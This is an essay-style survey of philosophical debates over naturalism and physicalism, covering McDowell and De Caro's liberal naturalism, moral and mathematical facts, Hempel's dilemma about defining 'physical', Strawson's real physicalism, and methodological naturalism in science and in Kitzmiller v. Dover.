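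McDowell's reminder about growing up is a good answer to anyone who finds reasons ghostly, but it does not show that scientists must leave them out. Wright argues that they must. Even if Paul's beliefs and desires are states of his brain, explaining how these states moved his hand does not show that phoning was sensible. Wright calls the idea that scientific concepts could show this "as desperately implausible as it is hazy," though he also complains that McDowell brushes aside the philosophers who have tried to explain meaning scientifically.

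A nonreductive physicalist can accept Wright's argument, because it is about explanation. McDowell disagrees with physicalists only if he thinks the physical facts don't settle everything, and he hesitates about this. He doubts that Paul's movement could be free if it also falls under a natural law when a physiologist describes it. He says the simplest solution is that only some events fall under natural laws, but admits that he would then have to explain how free actions relate to the bodily machinery that makes them possible.

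### De Caro and Macarthur's program

Mario De Caro and David Macarthur turned this outlook into a program with two collections of essays, *Naturalism in Question* (2004) and *Naturalism and Normativity* (2010), and a handbook in 2022. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Naturalism and Normativity*, the contributors to the 2010 volume hold several different forms of naturalism. Their common opponent is scientific naturalism, the view that the natural sciences, or physics alone, set the limits of what exists and what people can know. De Caro (2023), in *Between the Placement Problem and the Reconciliation Problem*, defines liberal naturalism by three theses:

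- Some real things are not reducible to the things that a science-based account of the world includes, but are compatible with them.
- Some legitimate ways of understanding, such as conceptual analysis and introspection, are not reducible to scientific understanding but are compatible with it.
- On some questions, philosophy differs from science in content, method and purpose, though it should not be at odds with science.

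De Caro argues that scientific naturalists cannot fit consciousness, free will or morality into their view of the world. They can try to reduce these to something scientific, but no reduction has won wide acceptance, and De Caro says philosophers of chemistry doubt even the reduction of chemistry to physics. They can deny that these things exist. Or they can say, as Chomsky does on some questions, that human minds are too limited to understand them, which De Caro regards as close to admitting defeat. This argument is less damaging to physicalism than to scientific naturalism, because physicalism does not require one theory to reduce to another.

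Liberal naturalists have to explain how the everyday picture of the world relates to the scientific one. Some say that the two pictures are unconnected. Others say that everyday features emerge from physical ones. The remaining option De Caro lists is that everything supervenes on the physical. But many philosophers define physicalism this way. A liberal naturalist who holds that this supervenience is metaphysically necessary accepts at least the minimum that physicalists require, and disagrees with many of them only about what explains what.

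Raleigh points out in *The Emptiness of Naturalism* (2025) that debates about what belongs in nature usually concern causation. If moral facts affect what people do, for example, they seem to compete with brain processes that are already enough to produce the action. If they affect nothing, it is hard to see how anyone could know about them. Strict physicalists can avoid both problems by identifying moral facts with physical facts, reinterpreting what moral claims mean, or denying that moral facts exist. They have similar options for reasons and numbers.

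### Reasons and norms

A physicalist might say that Paul's having a reason to phone is just the fact that he wants the pain to stop and phoning would probably stop it. Goldman similarly held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The account of Paul's reason faces a difficulty because people can want things they have no good reason to want. If Paul wanted to keep his toothache so that people would feel sorry for him, it apparently implies that he would have no reason to see a dentist.

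Quine reinterprets the norms of good reasoning as advice about successful prediction. Other philosophers deny that there are any such norms, or even any beliefs. Alex Rosenberg holds that only fermions, bosons and what they make up exist. Lynne Baker called the denial of beliefs a threat of "cognitive suicide," since someone who denies that there are beliefs cannot consistently claim to believe that there are none. Those who deny beliefs can reply that they intend to replace the word "belief," but they have to keep using it until they have a replacement.

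Liberal naturalists think none of this is necessary. Many follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose approach the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies as non-scientistic naturalism. There may be no single physical or psychological state that explains how a person goes on using the word "toothache" correctly in new cases. Wittgenstein looked at how people use the word to find out what makes a use correct. Speaking and judging are activities with standards, and they need no special realm of meanings.

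This also gives liberal naturalists a way to explain how people know about reasons. Paul's tooth affects him, and so do his conversations about dentists. He learned from other people to treat such facts as reasons. McDowell adds that reasons and the human ability to recognize them are intelligible only together, so people's ability to recognize them isn't a lucky accident. But people can also learn to treat bad reasons as good. A liberal naturalist can say that they discover such mistakes by weighing those reasons against others, much as Neurath's sailors repair their ship at sea. A physicalist will reply that this account mentions only ordinary facts and training, and will ask what is added by the further fact that something is a reason.

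### Moral facts

Suppose the receptionist wants to leave early, so she lies to Paul that the dentist is away. Someone could know every natural fact about this lie, including how much longer Paul suffers because of it, and still ask whether it was wrong. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that this question remains open however completely one describes a situation in natural terms. He concluded that moral facts are not natural facts.

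Physicalists who want to identify moral facts with natural ones can answer Moore's open question argument in either of the ways they answer the zombie argument. Papineau's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both. Jackson thinks that with enough information and reflection, people could deduce the moral facts, so Moore's question only seems open. Others compare wrongness with water, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is.

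Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard instead hold that someone who calls a lie wrong is expressing an attitude rather than a belief about a fact. J. L. Mackie thought that moral judgments do express beliefs about facts, but that all of these beliefs are false.

A liberal naturalist can say that the lie really was wrong and that its wrongness needs no translation into other terms. On an Aristotelian version of this view, what is good for human beings depends on their capacities and on what they need to live well, so some facts about people already matter ethically. Philippa Foot took this approach in *Natural Goodness* (2001), comparing a vice in a person to a defect in a plant, such as weak roots in an oak. Eckert (2025) asks in what sense an Aristotelian ethics needs a consistent philosophy of nature, and argues that Foot aimed to provide one. Foot has to say which facts about people matter,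 and biology alone would not show that kindness is the virtue, since biologists might find that aggression is just as typical of human beings. A liberal naturalist can rely on ethical judgment to select the relevant facts, but a strict physicalist will say that this assumes what Foot was supposed to explain.

Moore has a harder time explaining how people know moral facts. If all physical effects have physically based causes, and moral facts are not among those causes, then moral facts do not affect anyone's eyes, ears or brain. Moore's followers proposed a special faculty of moral intuition. Papineau objects that this faculty would eventually have to affect people's words and movements, which already have sufficient physical causes. David Enoch suggests instead that people are entitled to believe in moral facts because they cannot deliberate without them, an argument similar to Putnam's for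 numbers.

McDowell's liberal naturalism does not posit the special faculty. Paul's friends see that the lie was cruel because they know that he was in pain and that the receptionist knew it, and because they have learned what cruelty is. This plausibly describes how people make moral judgments. It is less helpful when two groups have learned to judge the same act differently, since each could explain its own judgments in the same way.

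### Numbers

Numbers are not in space or time, so hardly anyone identifies them with physical things. A physicalist whose claim covers only the concrete world does not have to account for them, but one who thinks that everything is physical has to do without them. Hartry Field attempted this in *Science Without Numbers* (1980). He rewrote Newton's theory of gravity in terms of points of space and time and relations among them, instead of numbers.

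Counting shows the idea on a small scale. The dentist can say that Paul has exactly two upper cavities without mentioning the number two:

∃x ∃y (Ux ∧ Uy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Uz → z = x ∨ z = y))

It means that there is an upper cavity x and a different upper cavity y, and that every upper cavity is one of these. She can say in the same way that he has exactly three lower cavities. If no cavity is both upper and lower, and there are no others, it follows by logic alone that he has exactly five. She would just add 2 and 3. In Field's view, arithmetic is a useful fiction that gives her a shortcut to conclusions about cavities she could have reached without it.

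Many philosophers doubt that every scientific theory can be rewritten in this way. Others argue that some explanations need numbers. Alan Baker argues that cicadas benefit from emerging every 13 or 17 years because these numbers are prime, so the cicadas rarely coincide with predators that have shorter cycles. Field's supporters can answer that this is a fact about lengths of time, and that numbers are only a convenient way to describe it.

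Crispin Wright, who reviewed McDowell's book, is a leading defender of a different approach to arithmetical knowledge. He starts from the principle that the number of forks equals the number of knives if and only if the forks and knives can be paired off one to one, and similarly for anything else people count. From this principle and a strong form of logic, he derives the basic laws of arithmetic. If the principle is just a definition of "number," people can know arithmetic without contact with numbers. But critics doubt that a definition could guarantee that numbers exist.

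A liberal naturalist can simply include numbers in nature, and Matteo Morganti says there is no reason not to. But this doesn't explain how people know about numbers, since numbers affect nothing. Kurt Gödel seems to have favored a faculty of mathematical intuition, which raises the same problem as moral intuition. Raleigh's essay gives a better reply, that if all legitimate inquiry required observation and measurement, pure mathematics would not be legitimate. Few people would give up mathematics for a theory of knowledge, so this is a good reason to reject that theory, but it doesn't explain why mathematicians are so often right. McDowell's account of reasons doesn't help much either, because it is hard to believe that 7 would not be prime if nobody had learned a language.

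### Stroud's dilemma

In his address "The Charm of Naturalism," Stroud compared naturalism to world peace. Almost everyone swears allegiance to it, but they disagree once someone specifies what it involves. Stroud (1996) argues that a naturalist must either keep a fixed and restrictive idea of nature or let it grow. Those who keep it fixed will be under pressure to distort or deny what they want to explain, especially when they study human beings. For example, a psychologist who thinks there are no reasons will have trouble describing someone's decision to phone the dentist. Those who let the idea grow will accept whatever they need to make sense of the world. In a passage that Raleigh quotes, Stroud says they might as well drop the word "naturalism" and "call it open-mindedness." A similar difficulty arises for anyone who tries to define "physical."

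De Caro answers that liberal naturalists do not accept just anything. He admits that creationism and Descartes's dualism are logically compatible with science, in the sense that they would violate no scientific law if true. But he also thinks people should not add new kinds of thing in areas where scientists already have good explanations. This excludes intelligent design, the theory that a higher intelligence guides evolution, because the theory of natural selection, together with genetics, has "no dramatic shortcomings." He also excludes mystical intuition as a source of knowledge.

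The test works well for evolution but not for the soul. De Caro thinks scientists have not accounted for consciousness, so his test does not by itself rule out a nonphysical soul that accounts for it. He needs a further reason to reject Descartes's view, such as the evidence that only physical causes move the body. Strict physicalists appeal to that evidence too.

McDowell has a simpler reply, because he doesn't need "natural" to exclude much. He uses the word to ease a worry that arises when people equate nature with the realm of law, so people who have never had that worry don't need the word.

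Raleigh argues that disputes over the label "naturalism" are purely verbal, and cites Stroud, who had already concluded that the term is an empty slogan. But open-mindedness is not a trivial position, since scientific naturalists like Rosenberg reject it. De Caro's theses commit him to the claim that there are real things and ways of knowing that the natural sciences will never replace, and that claim could be false.

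### Thomas Nagel's purposive laws

Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel) tests the limits of this open-mindedness. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) he argues that current physics and evolutionary biology cannot explain why there are creatures that are conscious, reason well and recognize what is valuable. He suggests that there may be teleological laws, which favor certain developments because of what they lead to. Nagel is an atheist and does not propose a designer.

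Ordinary physical laws connect a system's present state with what can happen next. Suppose they allow a mixture of molecules to develop in several ways, one of which is a step towards living things. A teleological law would make that step more likely than the ordinary laws alone do. This is possible only if the ordinary laws leave more than one future open, a condition Nagel accepts.

Nagel's proposal is partly a response to the problem of moral knowledge. Sharon Street argued that if natural selection shaped people's moral judgments, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those judgments matched moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. She took this as a reason to reject such truths. Nagel agrees that a purely Darwinian explanation of moral judgment conflicts with the existence of these truths, but he is more confident in the truths than in the explanation, so he concludes that natural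 selection is not the whole explanation. If the universe tends to produce creatures that can recognize value, the match is no longer a coincidence.

Whether Nagel's laws are natural depends on how "natural" is defined. They pass the tests that Chalmers and Gertler use, because they are laws and involve no gods or spirits. They pass De Caro's test only in part. It would admit a new principle to explain consciousness, which he thinks scientists have not explained, but not one that steers the evolution of bodies, which he thinks they have. Nagel's laws would do both. Nagel could reply that natural selection explains how living things change but not how the first ones arose.

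His view also goes much further than McDowell's. McDowell leaves the behavior of molecules to scientists and adds only that people can understand human life in another way. Nagel's laws would change how often certain chemical reactions occur, which conflicts with the view that the physical circumstances fix the chances of every physical event. His laws would also be easier to test, since chemists could check whether complex molecules form more often than the known laws predict. But Nagel does not formulate any particular law, so chemists do not yet know which reactions to check.

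## What counts as physical

Stroud's dilemma about "natural" also applies to "physical." Physicalists usually say that something is physical if it belongs to the subject matter of physics, but physicists keep changing their theories. If "physical" covers whatever physicists end up describing, then physicalists claim only that the world is as scientists will eventually find it, which a naturalist who trusts scientists already believes.

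### Hempel's dilemma

Hempel raised the problem in 1980, in comments on a book by Nelson Goodman. Neurath had claimed that the language of physics could serve for all the sciences, and Hempel asked which physics he meant. Eighteenth-century physicists wrote about "caloric fluid," a substance they thought heat consisted of, and there is no such thing. Today's physicists will have to revise their language too. Hempel was criticizing a claim about language, but in 1985 Geoffrey Hellman turned the criticism against physicalism as a claim about what exists. Stoljar, in *Hempel's Dilemma*, sets out the argument in three premises:

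1. If physical properties are by definition the ones that current physical theory describes, physicalism is false.
2. If physical properties are by definition the ones that an ideal physical theory would describe, nobody knows what physicalism claims.
3. Physical properties are by definition one or the other.

So either physicalism is false or nobody knows what it claims.

Current physics is unfinished. Ney's *Physicalism, Not Scientism* gives the example of neutrinos, which particle physicists thought had no mass until experiments in the late 1990s. Dark matter makes up an estimated 27 percent of the universe and dark energy 68 percent, and physicists have almost no idea what either is. Physicists have also not managed to combine quantum field theory with general relativity. If present theories leave out a property that does not depend on anything in them, then the things physicists now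 describe do not determine everything.

An ideal theory would be complete, but nobody knows what it would contain. Someone can call its basic properties F, G and H and say that everything depends on them. Stoljar compares this with referring to a person as "the inventor of the zip" without knowing who that was.

Other critics object that physicalism defined by a finished physics would be trivial. Physicists study every system, whereas biologists study only living ones, so one might think that a finished physics must cover everything. Suppose Chalmers is right, and physicists one day add experience and the psychophysical laws to their theory. Everything would then fit the finished theory, and Chalmers would count as a physicalist.

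Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor brought the dilemma to wide attention in *There is No Question of Physicalism* (1990). According to Stoljar, they hold that physicalism has no true formulation worth assessing, so philosophers of mind who argue about it have nothing to argue about. Stoljar finds it incredible that Thomas Hobbes and Smart, who accepted physicalism, and Descartes and C. D. Broad, who denied it, were all so confused.

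Stoljar also points out that the best-known arguments about the mind do not need the word "physical." If the story of Mary works, it shows that facts about experience do not follow from facts that are not about experience, whether or not we call those other facts physical. On similar grounds, Barbara Montero has suggested that philosophers ask whether the world is fundamentally nonmental instead of whether it is fundamentally physical.

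Philosophers disagree about whether Hempel's dilemma is also a problem for dualists. Erez Firt, Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker argue in *Hempel's Dilemma* (2022) that it threatens any theory, including dualism, that explains experience by a deep structure that later theorists may revise. Buzaglo replies in *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma* (2024) that it is a challenge only for physicalists, because they depend on physical science to give their claim content. Buzaglo's reply seems right about a dualist who says that experience is a basic feature of the world, since that claim does not mention physics. But a dualist who says only that the mind is "not physical" still has to explain what "physical" means.

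### Physics now and physics later

Lewis sought a middle ground between current and ideal physics. He took physicalism to be the claim that a complete and correct theory of the world would be "something not too different from present-day physics, though presumably somewhat improved." Ney answers that this claim is only slightly less likely to be false than one based on current physics, because she expects physics to go through substantial revolutions before it is anywhere near complete.

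Melnyk defines the physical by current physics and admits that physicalism, so defined, is very likely false. He thinks one can still be a physicalist, because scientists are in the same position with their best theories. Most past theories have failed, but a scientist can still prefer a current one if it is more probable than the rivals people have actually formulated. "Physicalism is false" is not such a rival, since it explains nothing. Someone could therefore give physicalism a probability of 10 percent and remain a physicalist, as long as they gave dualism and every other rival a lower one.

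Wilson (2005), in *On Characterizing the Physical*, objects that general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics contradict each other. They cannot both be true, so together they cannot be more probable than any rival. Scientists tolerate the contradiction because they think both theories are on the right track. But a theory is on the right track if it is close to the truth, and one could measure how close only by comparing it with a better theory, and ultimately with the ideal one. Melnyk might answer that a physicalist needs only the list of things that current physicists describe, such as mass and charge, and that a list can be correct even if the laws conflict. But dark matter is probably not on that list.

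Janice Dowell defines the physical by ideal physics and tries to say enough about that physics in advance to give physicalism content. She takes the basic physical things to be those in the complete scientific theory of the world's most fundamental elements. A scientific theory fits things into a unified pattern of laws that people can use for explanation and prediction, so nothing with miraculous powers could be physical.

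The Vienna Circle rejected vitalism for a similar reason. The embryologist Hans Driesch had found that the cells of a young sea urchin embryo can become any kind of cell in the adult. He inferred that every organism has an "entelechy" that directs its growth, and he said this was no different from physicists explaining the behavior of iron by magnetism. Carnap replied that physicists had also stated testable laws for magnets, while Driesch had stated no laws for entelechies.

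Dowell's physicalism is therefore not trivial, but it mainly excludes lawlessness, which many naturalists also exclude. She accepts that if quarks turned out to be conscious in a lawful way, their consciousness could be physical, and she suggests that people think otherwise only because they cannot believe physicists would ever say such a thing. On her definition, a physicalist could believe in Chalmers's basic experiences, provided they belonged to the same fundamental theory as charge and mass. Physicalism would still go beyond naturalism in one respect, because it requires everything else to depend on the things in that theory. In Melnyk's patchwork world, where no science is more basic than the others, naturalism is true and Dowell's physicalism is false.

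Stoljar objects to any definition of the physical that relies on a single theory, whether current or ideal. In the fourteenth century, Jean Buridan held that a thrower gives a stone an "impetus" that keeps it moving until the air and the stone's weight wear it down. Stones have no impetus, so it does not appear in today's physics and will not appear in a true final theory. But impetus is surely a physical property, and a world that worked as Buridan thought would be just as physical as ours. Whatever theory one picks, there could be another physical theory that describes other properties. Including every theory that anyone ever formulates does not help either. If Neanderthals had outlasted *Homo sapiens* and never developed science, nobody would have had a theory of mass, but mass would still have been physical.

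Stoljar concludes that the third premise of the dilemma is false, because "physical theory" must mean a kind of theory, not a particular one. He is right about the premise, but he leaves open what the kind is. His article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Buridan's theory, Descartes's, Newton's and quantum mechanics might share only a family resemblance. Hempel ended by complaining that it is unclear what a "physical phenomenon" is, and that complaint still stands. According to PhilPapers, Stoljar's 2010 book concludes that no thesis that might be true deserves the name "physicalism."

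### Rocks and tables

One way to avoid choosing a theory is to start from examples. Rocks, planets and tables are clearly physical objects, so perhaps a property is physical if a complete account of such objects and their parts would mention it. This covers impetus, since rocks would have had it if Buridan had been right. It also fits an idea behind much physicalism, that humans aren't special and our minds consist of the same sorts of things as tables and chairs. Tiehen connects this idea with the work of D. Gene Witmer.

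But gravitational forces and the wave functions of quantum mechanics, which every physicalist accepts, are not ordinary objects or obvious parts of them. The definition also puts no limit on what rocks might turn out to be like. If every rock had a mind, having a mind would be a property of rocks and so would be physical, but many people would say physicalism had turned out to be false.

Stoljar replies that every definition by example has this weakness. If "red" meant "the color of things like blood," someone who thought blood was green would have misunderstood the word "red," when he is only mistaken about blood. The reply shows that "physical" is no worse off than "red," but not what to say about the rocks.

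*Let's Get 'Physical'* (2023) discusses Ned Markosian's simpler definition, on which a physical object is one that has a location in space. By this definition, a ghost in a hallway would be a physical object.

### Nothing fundamentally mental

The case of the conscious rocks suggests defining the physical directly as whatever is not mental. Philosophers call this the *via negativa*, or negative way. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, defend it for use in a causal argument for physicalism. One premise of that argument is that preceding physical conditions and laws determine every physical event, so far as anything determines it. Elsewhere Papineau says people can use "physical" this way without knowing everything a complete physics would contain, as long as they know it won't contain feelings or thoughts.

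Defining the physical as "not mental" gives the wrong results. Vitalists did not think the life force was a mind, so it would count as physical, and so would Moore's non-natural moral facts. The definition would also refute the identity theory without any physiological evidence, because if pain is identical with the firing of C-fibers, then that firing is mental and therefore not physical.

Wilson's version avoids these results by counting something as physical if current or ideal physics treats it approximately accurately and it is not fundamentally mental. Paul's pain can then consist wholly of physical things, as long as none of them is fundamentally mental. Conscious quarks would not be physical, and neither would a mental force that first appears in complex brains and is not made up of anything simpler.

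Montero asks why philosophers should settle in advance whether anything fundamental is mental and leave all the other questions to physicists. She calls this division "oddly ad hoc." It would seem more ad hoc if physicalists also had to add that particles are not moral agents, that there is no fundamental force of beauty, and so on. Wilson answers that nothing can act morally or respond to beauty unless it has a mind, so her one condition already covers these cases. It would also rule out miracles if they depend on the will of a god or an angel.

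Wilson does not claim that the condition follows from the meaning of "physical." Chemists once included containing oxygen in the definition of an acid, and then found that hydrochloric acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. She thinks that what belongs in such a definition depends on what people use the word for. Philosophers now use "physical" mainly to state the mind–body problem, the problem of how creatures with minds can arise from things without them. If the basic parts of matter could have minds and still be physical, human consciousness would be no more puzzling than human weight. "Physicalism" would also cover panpsychism, one of the views philosophers want to contrast it with.

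Wilson also rejects Dowell's explanation that people find conscious quarks incompatible with physicalism because such particles would be incredible. Particles that traced out extremely complicated geometric patterns would be just as incredible, but nobody would take their discovery to refute physicalism.

Of the definitions so far, Wilson's draws the clearest line between physicalism and naturalism. If physicists found good evidence of basic minds, naturalists could accept it, but physicalists in Wilson's sense would have been wrong. However, the definition also rules out some worlds that look possible. Stoljar imagines a world whose basic properties are both mental and physical. He finds it far-fetched but thinks a definition shouldn't exclude it. Christopher Devlin Brown describes a universe that is fundamental only as a whole and contains just one mental system. He argues that its fundamental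 level might be mental although everything in it is plausibly physical.

### Structure and cause

Physical theories might also have a kind of vocabulary in common. Bertrand Russell suggested in 1927 that physics describes the world in purely logical and mathematical terms. Philosophers who follow him now usually allow terms for causes and laws as well. On this approach, a physicist who says that an electron has negative charge is saying how it and other things affect each other. Future physicists will describe different structures in the same kind of terms, so a physicalist can say today what kind of terms any physical theory will use.

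Stoljar doubts that the vocabulary of mathematics and causes is enough. Physicists talk about mass, energy, electrons and protons, and replacing all of these terms would be ambitious. Physicists often study mathematical models whose only features are structural, but physicalism is about the things those models represent. The definition may also let in too much. If Driesch had stated exact laws for his entelechies, the entelechies too would have had a causal structure that could be written down, and it is unclear why they would not count as physical.

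Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, uses structure in another way. Gyenis says that one theory supervenes on a second if the second's "empirical structure" refines the first's. Roughly, the second theory draws every distinction the first does, and perhaps finer ones. Gyenis's physicalism is the claim that the current special sciences, such as psychology, supervene on both current and future physics. Gyenis argues that this claim avoids both sides of Hempel's dilemma because it mentions both current and future physics, and thinks it deserves to be called physicalism. But the claim is about what theories can distinguish, and a dualist could apparently accept it, since if Chalmers's laws are correct, any difference that psychologists find between Paul's toothache and an itch comes with a difference in his brain.

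### Physicalism as an attitude

Bas van Fraassen thinks that the search for a definition is a mistake. Whenever physicists have found something that did not fit the old idea of matter, materialists have changed the idea. According to Spurrett's summary in *Physicalism as an empirical hypothesis*, van Fraassen concludes that the thesis that there is nothing but matter rules out no theory, and that materialists suffer from "false consciousness" when they think they hold a thesis. In his view, they really have an attitude of deferring to the current sciences about what exists.

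Ney developed the idea in *Physicalism as an attitude* (2008), where she describes physicalism as a resolve to form one's beliefs about what exists "completely and solely according to what physics says exists." In *Physicalism, Not Scientism* she divides the attitude into three parts. Physicalists believe in the things current physicists describe, such as electrons and curved space-time. They reject whatever there is good reason to think physicists could never explain, such as souls and entelechies. They also expect physicists to explain more over time.

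An attitude cannot be true or false, so the incompleteness of physics does not refute it. The attitude still leads people to hold beliefs that they expect to revise. Ney compares them with an author who has checked every claim in a long book and admits in the preface that it probably contains a mistake. The author can be confident of each claim without being confident that they are all true.

Democritus is a problem for this account. Historians usually call him a materialist, but he cannot have deferred to physics, because physics did not yet exist as a science. One could reply that he deferred to a theory rather than a profession. But resolving to believe in exactly what a theory describes is hard to distinguish from believing the theory, and Hempel could ask which theory it is.

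The opposite problem arises in Ney's own example. Suppose that in the year 3000 physicists have to add irreducible minds to their theory. People with the physicalist attitude will then believe in those minds and agree with dualists about what exists, so it would be odd to keep calling them physicalists. Ney replies that one could still criticize them, since people with a different attitude might have reached the truth sooner. She adds that the physicalist's attitude would differ from the dualist's even if both led to the same beliefs there. Both replies may be correct, but neither is a reason to call these people physicalists.

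The proposal would make physicalism a policy about what to believe, as methodological naturalism is, and the two would differ mainly in which scientists one defers to. Sheldon accused naturalists of presenting a theory of what exists as a method, but if van Fraassen is right, physicalists have mistaken their method for a theory. Nobody could then refute physicalism by showing that zombies are possible, though the argument might persuade someone to give up the attitude.

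Some philosophers welcome a change of this kind. Dove's *Redefining Physicalism* (2018) treats physicalism as a research program in which physical scientists, psychologists and philosophers try to explain the mental in terms of the physical. Crane, in *Dualism, Monism, Physicalism*, argues that physicalists must not only deny dualism but also accept the authority of physical science about what exists and what people can know. Balázs Gimes, however, thinks that Roy Wood Sellars's materialism is a meaningful claim about the world that cannot be reduced to an attitude. In *The Fundamentality of Physics*, Ney herself describes physicalists as believing something about physics, though the belief she prefers does not require that physics ever be complete.

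Deferring to physicists is an attitude, while the claim that nothing is fundamentally mental is a thesis. If physicists in the year 3000 concluded that something mental is fundamental, people with the attitude would keep it and change their minds about what the world contains, while people who believed the thesis would find out that they had been wrong. The attitude describes well how many physicalists behave when theories change, and it may be why they believe what they do, but it is not what Democritus and Smart had in common.

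### Strawson's "real physicalism"

Galen Strawson's view is a good test of these definitions, because he calls himself a physicalist and most physicalists disagree with him. He holds that everything that exists is physical, and that experience certainly exists, since there is nothing we know better than experience. On his view, Paul's pain is therefore physical, including its painfulness, and "physical" cannot mean "describable by physicists." Strawson calls this position real physicalism.

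Russellian monism is a family of views that explain consciousness by the underlying nature of matter. If physicists describe only structure and behavior, they can tell us that electrons repel each other but not what an electron is like in itself. Some Russellian monists take this underlying nature to be a very simple kind of experience, which makes them panpsychists. Others think it is not yet experience but amounts to experience when matter is organized as it is in a brain.

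On either version, Paul's pain can make him phone the dentist without interfering with any physical law. Physiologists describe how the matter in his brain behaves, and the pain is part of what that matter is. The difficulty is explaining how one mind could be made of many simpler things. William James argued in 1890 that a hundred feelings packed together would still be a hundred separate feelings, none including any awareness of the others.

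Strawson reaches panpsychism by arguing that matter with no trace of experience could not give rise to experience just by being arranged in a certain way. Since people do have experiences, at least some of the basic constituents of matter must have them too. Whether this makes him a physicalist depends on the definition:

| Definition of "physical" | Is real physicalism a kind of physicalism? |
|---|---|
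| What current or ideal physics describes | Perhaps |
| What rocks, tables and their parts are like | Yes |
| What is not mental | No |
| What physics describes and is not fundamentally mental | No |
| What one can describe in terms of structure and cause | No |
| What people believe in if they defer entirely to physicists | No |

Tiehen explains why the first verdict is uncertain. Suppose "charge" names whatever makes charged things behave as they do. If a simple kind of experience does this, then physicists have been referring to that experience all along without knowing its nature, and it counts as physical. But if "charge" means only the pattern of behavior, physicists do not describe the experience behind it. On Dowell's view, the experience would still be physical if future physicists found a place for it in their laws.

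Strawson clearly counts as a physicalist under the definition by ordinary objects, since people and rocks are made of the same things. The structural definition clearly excludes him, because he thinks that matter has a nature beyond its structure. He also lacks the attitude Ney describes. He believes in something that he thinks physicists will never describe, so he does not take his view of what exists solely from them.

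Philosophers disagree about whether such verdicts count for or against the definitions. According to Tiehen, some prefer the definition by ordinary objects because it lets physicalists use panpsychism to understand consciousness. Others think physicalism should be a hard-headed view and that any definition that allows panpsychism is wrong. The choice of definition doesn't change what Strawson thinks the world is like, but it does affect what an argument for physicalism has to prove. If the experience in matter is physical, evidence that only physical things move the body doesn't count against Strawson.

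Real physicalism can be a form of naturalism on any of these definitions. Strawson does not believe in gods or souls, and the experiences he attributes to matter do not break any law of nature. In another paper listed on PhilPapers, Victor Tremblay-Baillargeon identifies simplicity, naturalism and the causal closure of the physical as motives for physicalism, and argues that Russellian monism satisfies all three. A naturalist who admits only the kinds of things that natural scientists study would still object, because no experiment could reveal what an electron is like in itself. Strawson's evidence comes from people's own brains, the one piece of matter he thinks they know from the inside, and a naturalist who follows Gertler in trusting introspection can accept it.

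## Whether science excludes the supernatural by rule or by evidence

Naturalists reject the supernatural even when they disagree about what counts as physical, but they give different reasons. Suppose Paul's toothache stops an hour after his sister prays for him. His dentist looks for a natural cause, such as the death of the nerve, and keeps looking even if she finds nothing at first. She is following methodological naturalism in science, the rule that scientific explanations do not appeal to supernatural causes. She may follow it because she thinks that scientists, as scientists, cannot consider whether the prayer worked, or because she thinks that they could have discovered that prayer stops toothaches but never have.

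### Two readings of the rule

Historians usually credit Paul de Vries, a Christian philosopher at Wheaton College in Illinois, with naming the rule "methodological naturalism". In a 1986 article, he distinguished this way of doing science, which leaves open whether God exists, from metaphysical naturalism, which denies that God exists. He thought Christians could accept the method because they had other sources of truth.

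Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman (2010), in *How not to attack Intelligent Design Creationism*, distinguish two readings of the rule against supernatural explanations in science. On the intrinsic reading, science is by its nature limited to natural causes, so scientists can neither confirm nor deny that anything supernatural exists. The US National Academy of Sciences took this position in a 1998 booklet on teaching evolution. On the provisory reading, scientists avoid supernatural explanations because such explanations have always failed while natural ones have kept succeeding, but strong enough evidence could change their minds.

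Boudry and colleagues defend the provisory reading and compare the rule to a decision by the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris. In 1775 the Academy announced that it would no longer consider proposals for perpetual motion machines, because every earlier machine had failed and examining new ones took a lot of time. But the decision did not place such machines outside science. A working one would have overturned basic physics, and physicists would have had to pay attention.

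Whether science excludes the supernatural by rule or by evidence, a dentist should look for a natural cause, but the two readings differ in what they imply about what exists. If scientists have tested supernatural explanations that could have succeeded, the failure of those explanations is evidence that nothing supernatural is at work. If a rule kept scientists from ever considering them, their absence from science is no evidence either way.

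### The rule in court

In *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005), a federal court adopted the intrinsic reading, that science excludes the supernatural by rule. The school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, had directed ninth-grade biology students to a book on intelligent design, and parents sued, arguing that this promoted religion in a public school. Judge John E. Jones agreed, and also ruled that intelligent design is not science because it fails to meet the "ground rules that limit science to testable, natural explanations." He wrote that science is attached to natural explanations "by definition and by convention." He relied on testimony from the biologist Kenneth Miller, the theologian John Haught and the philosopher Robert Pennock, and took no position on whether intelligent design is true.

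The rule was only one of three grounds, each of which Jones considered sufficient. He also found that proponents treated evidence against evolution as if it were evidence for design, and that scientists had refuted their objections to evolution. The main objection came from the biochemist Michael Behe, who argued that some biological systems, such as blood clotting, could not have evolved step by step because they would not work if any part were missing. Miller cited studies showing that the blood of whales, dolphins and puffer fish clots even though they lack parts of the clotting system Behe described.

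This part of the ruling does not depend on the rule that science excludes the supernatural. Behe made a claim that biologists could check, and they found it false. Jones added that testing this claim does not test design, because a system that evolution could not explain might have another natural explanation.

The rule's use at the trial is more controversial. Koperski, in *Two Bad Ways to Attack Intelligent Design and Two Good Ones* (2008), argues that Pennock relied on rejected claims to label intelligent design a pseudoscience.

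### Whether scientists could consider a supernatural cause

Pennock's simplest argument for the intrinsic reading is that any power people could understand through natural knowledge would by definition not be supernatural. If prayers reliably cured toothaches, the cures would be natural, and nobody could ever break the rule. As Boudry and colleagues point out, this makes the rule useless against intelligent design. If a designer had built part of a bacterium, biologists could examine the traces he left, so by Pennock's definition he would be natural and the theory would be allowed. Boudry and colleagues prefer to call something supernatural if its basis lies beyond the impersonal matter and energy, in space and time, that modern scientists describe. By this definition, a designer from outside the universe would be supernatural even if biologists proved that he existed.

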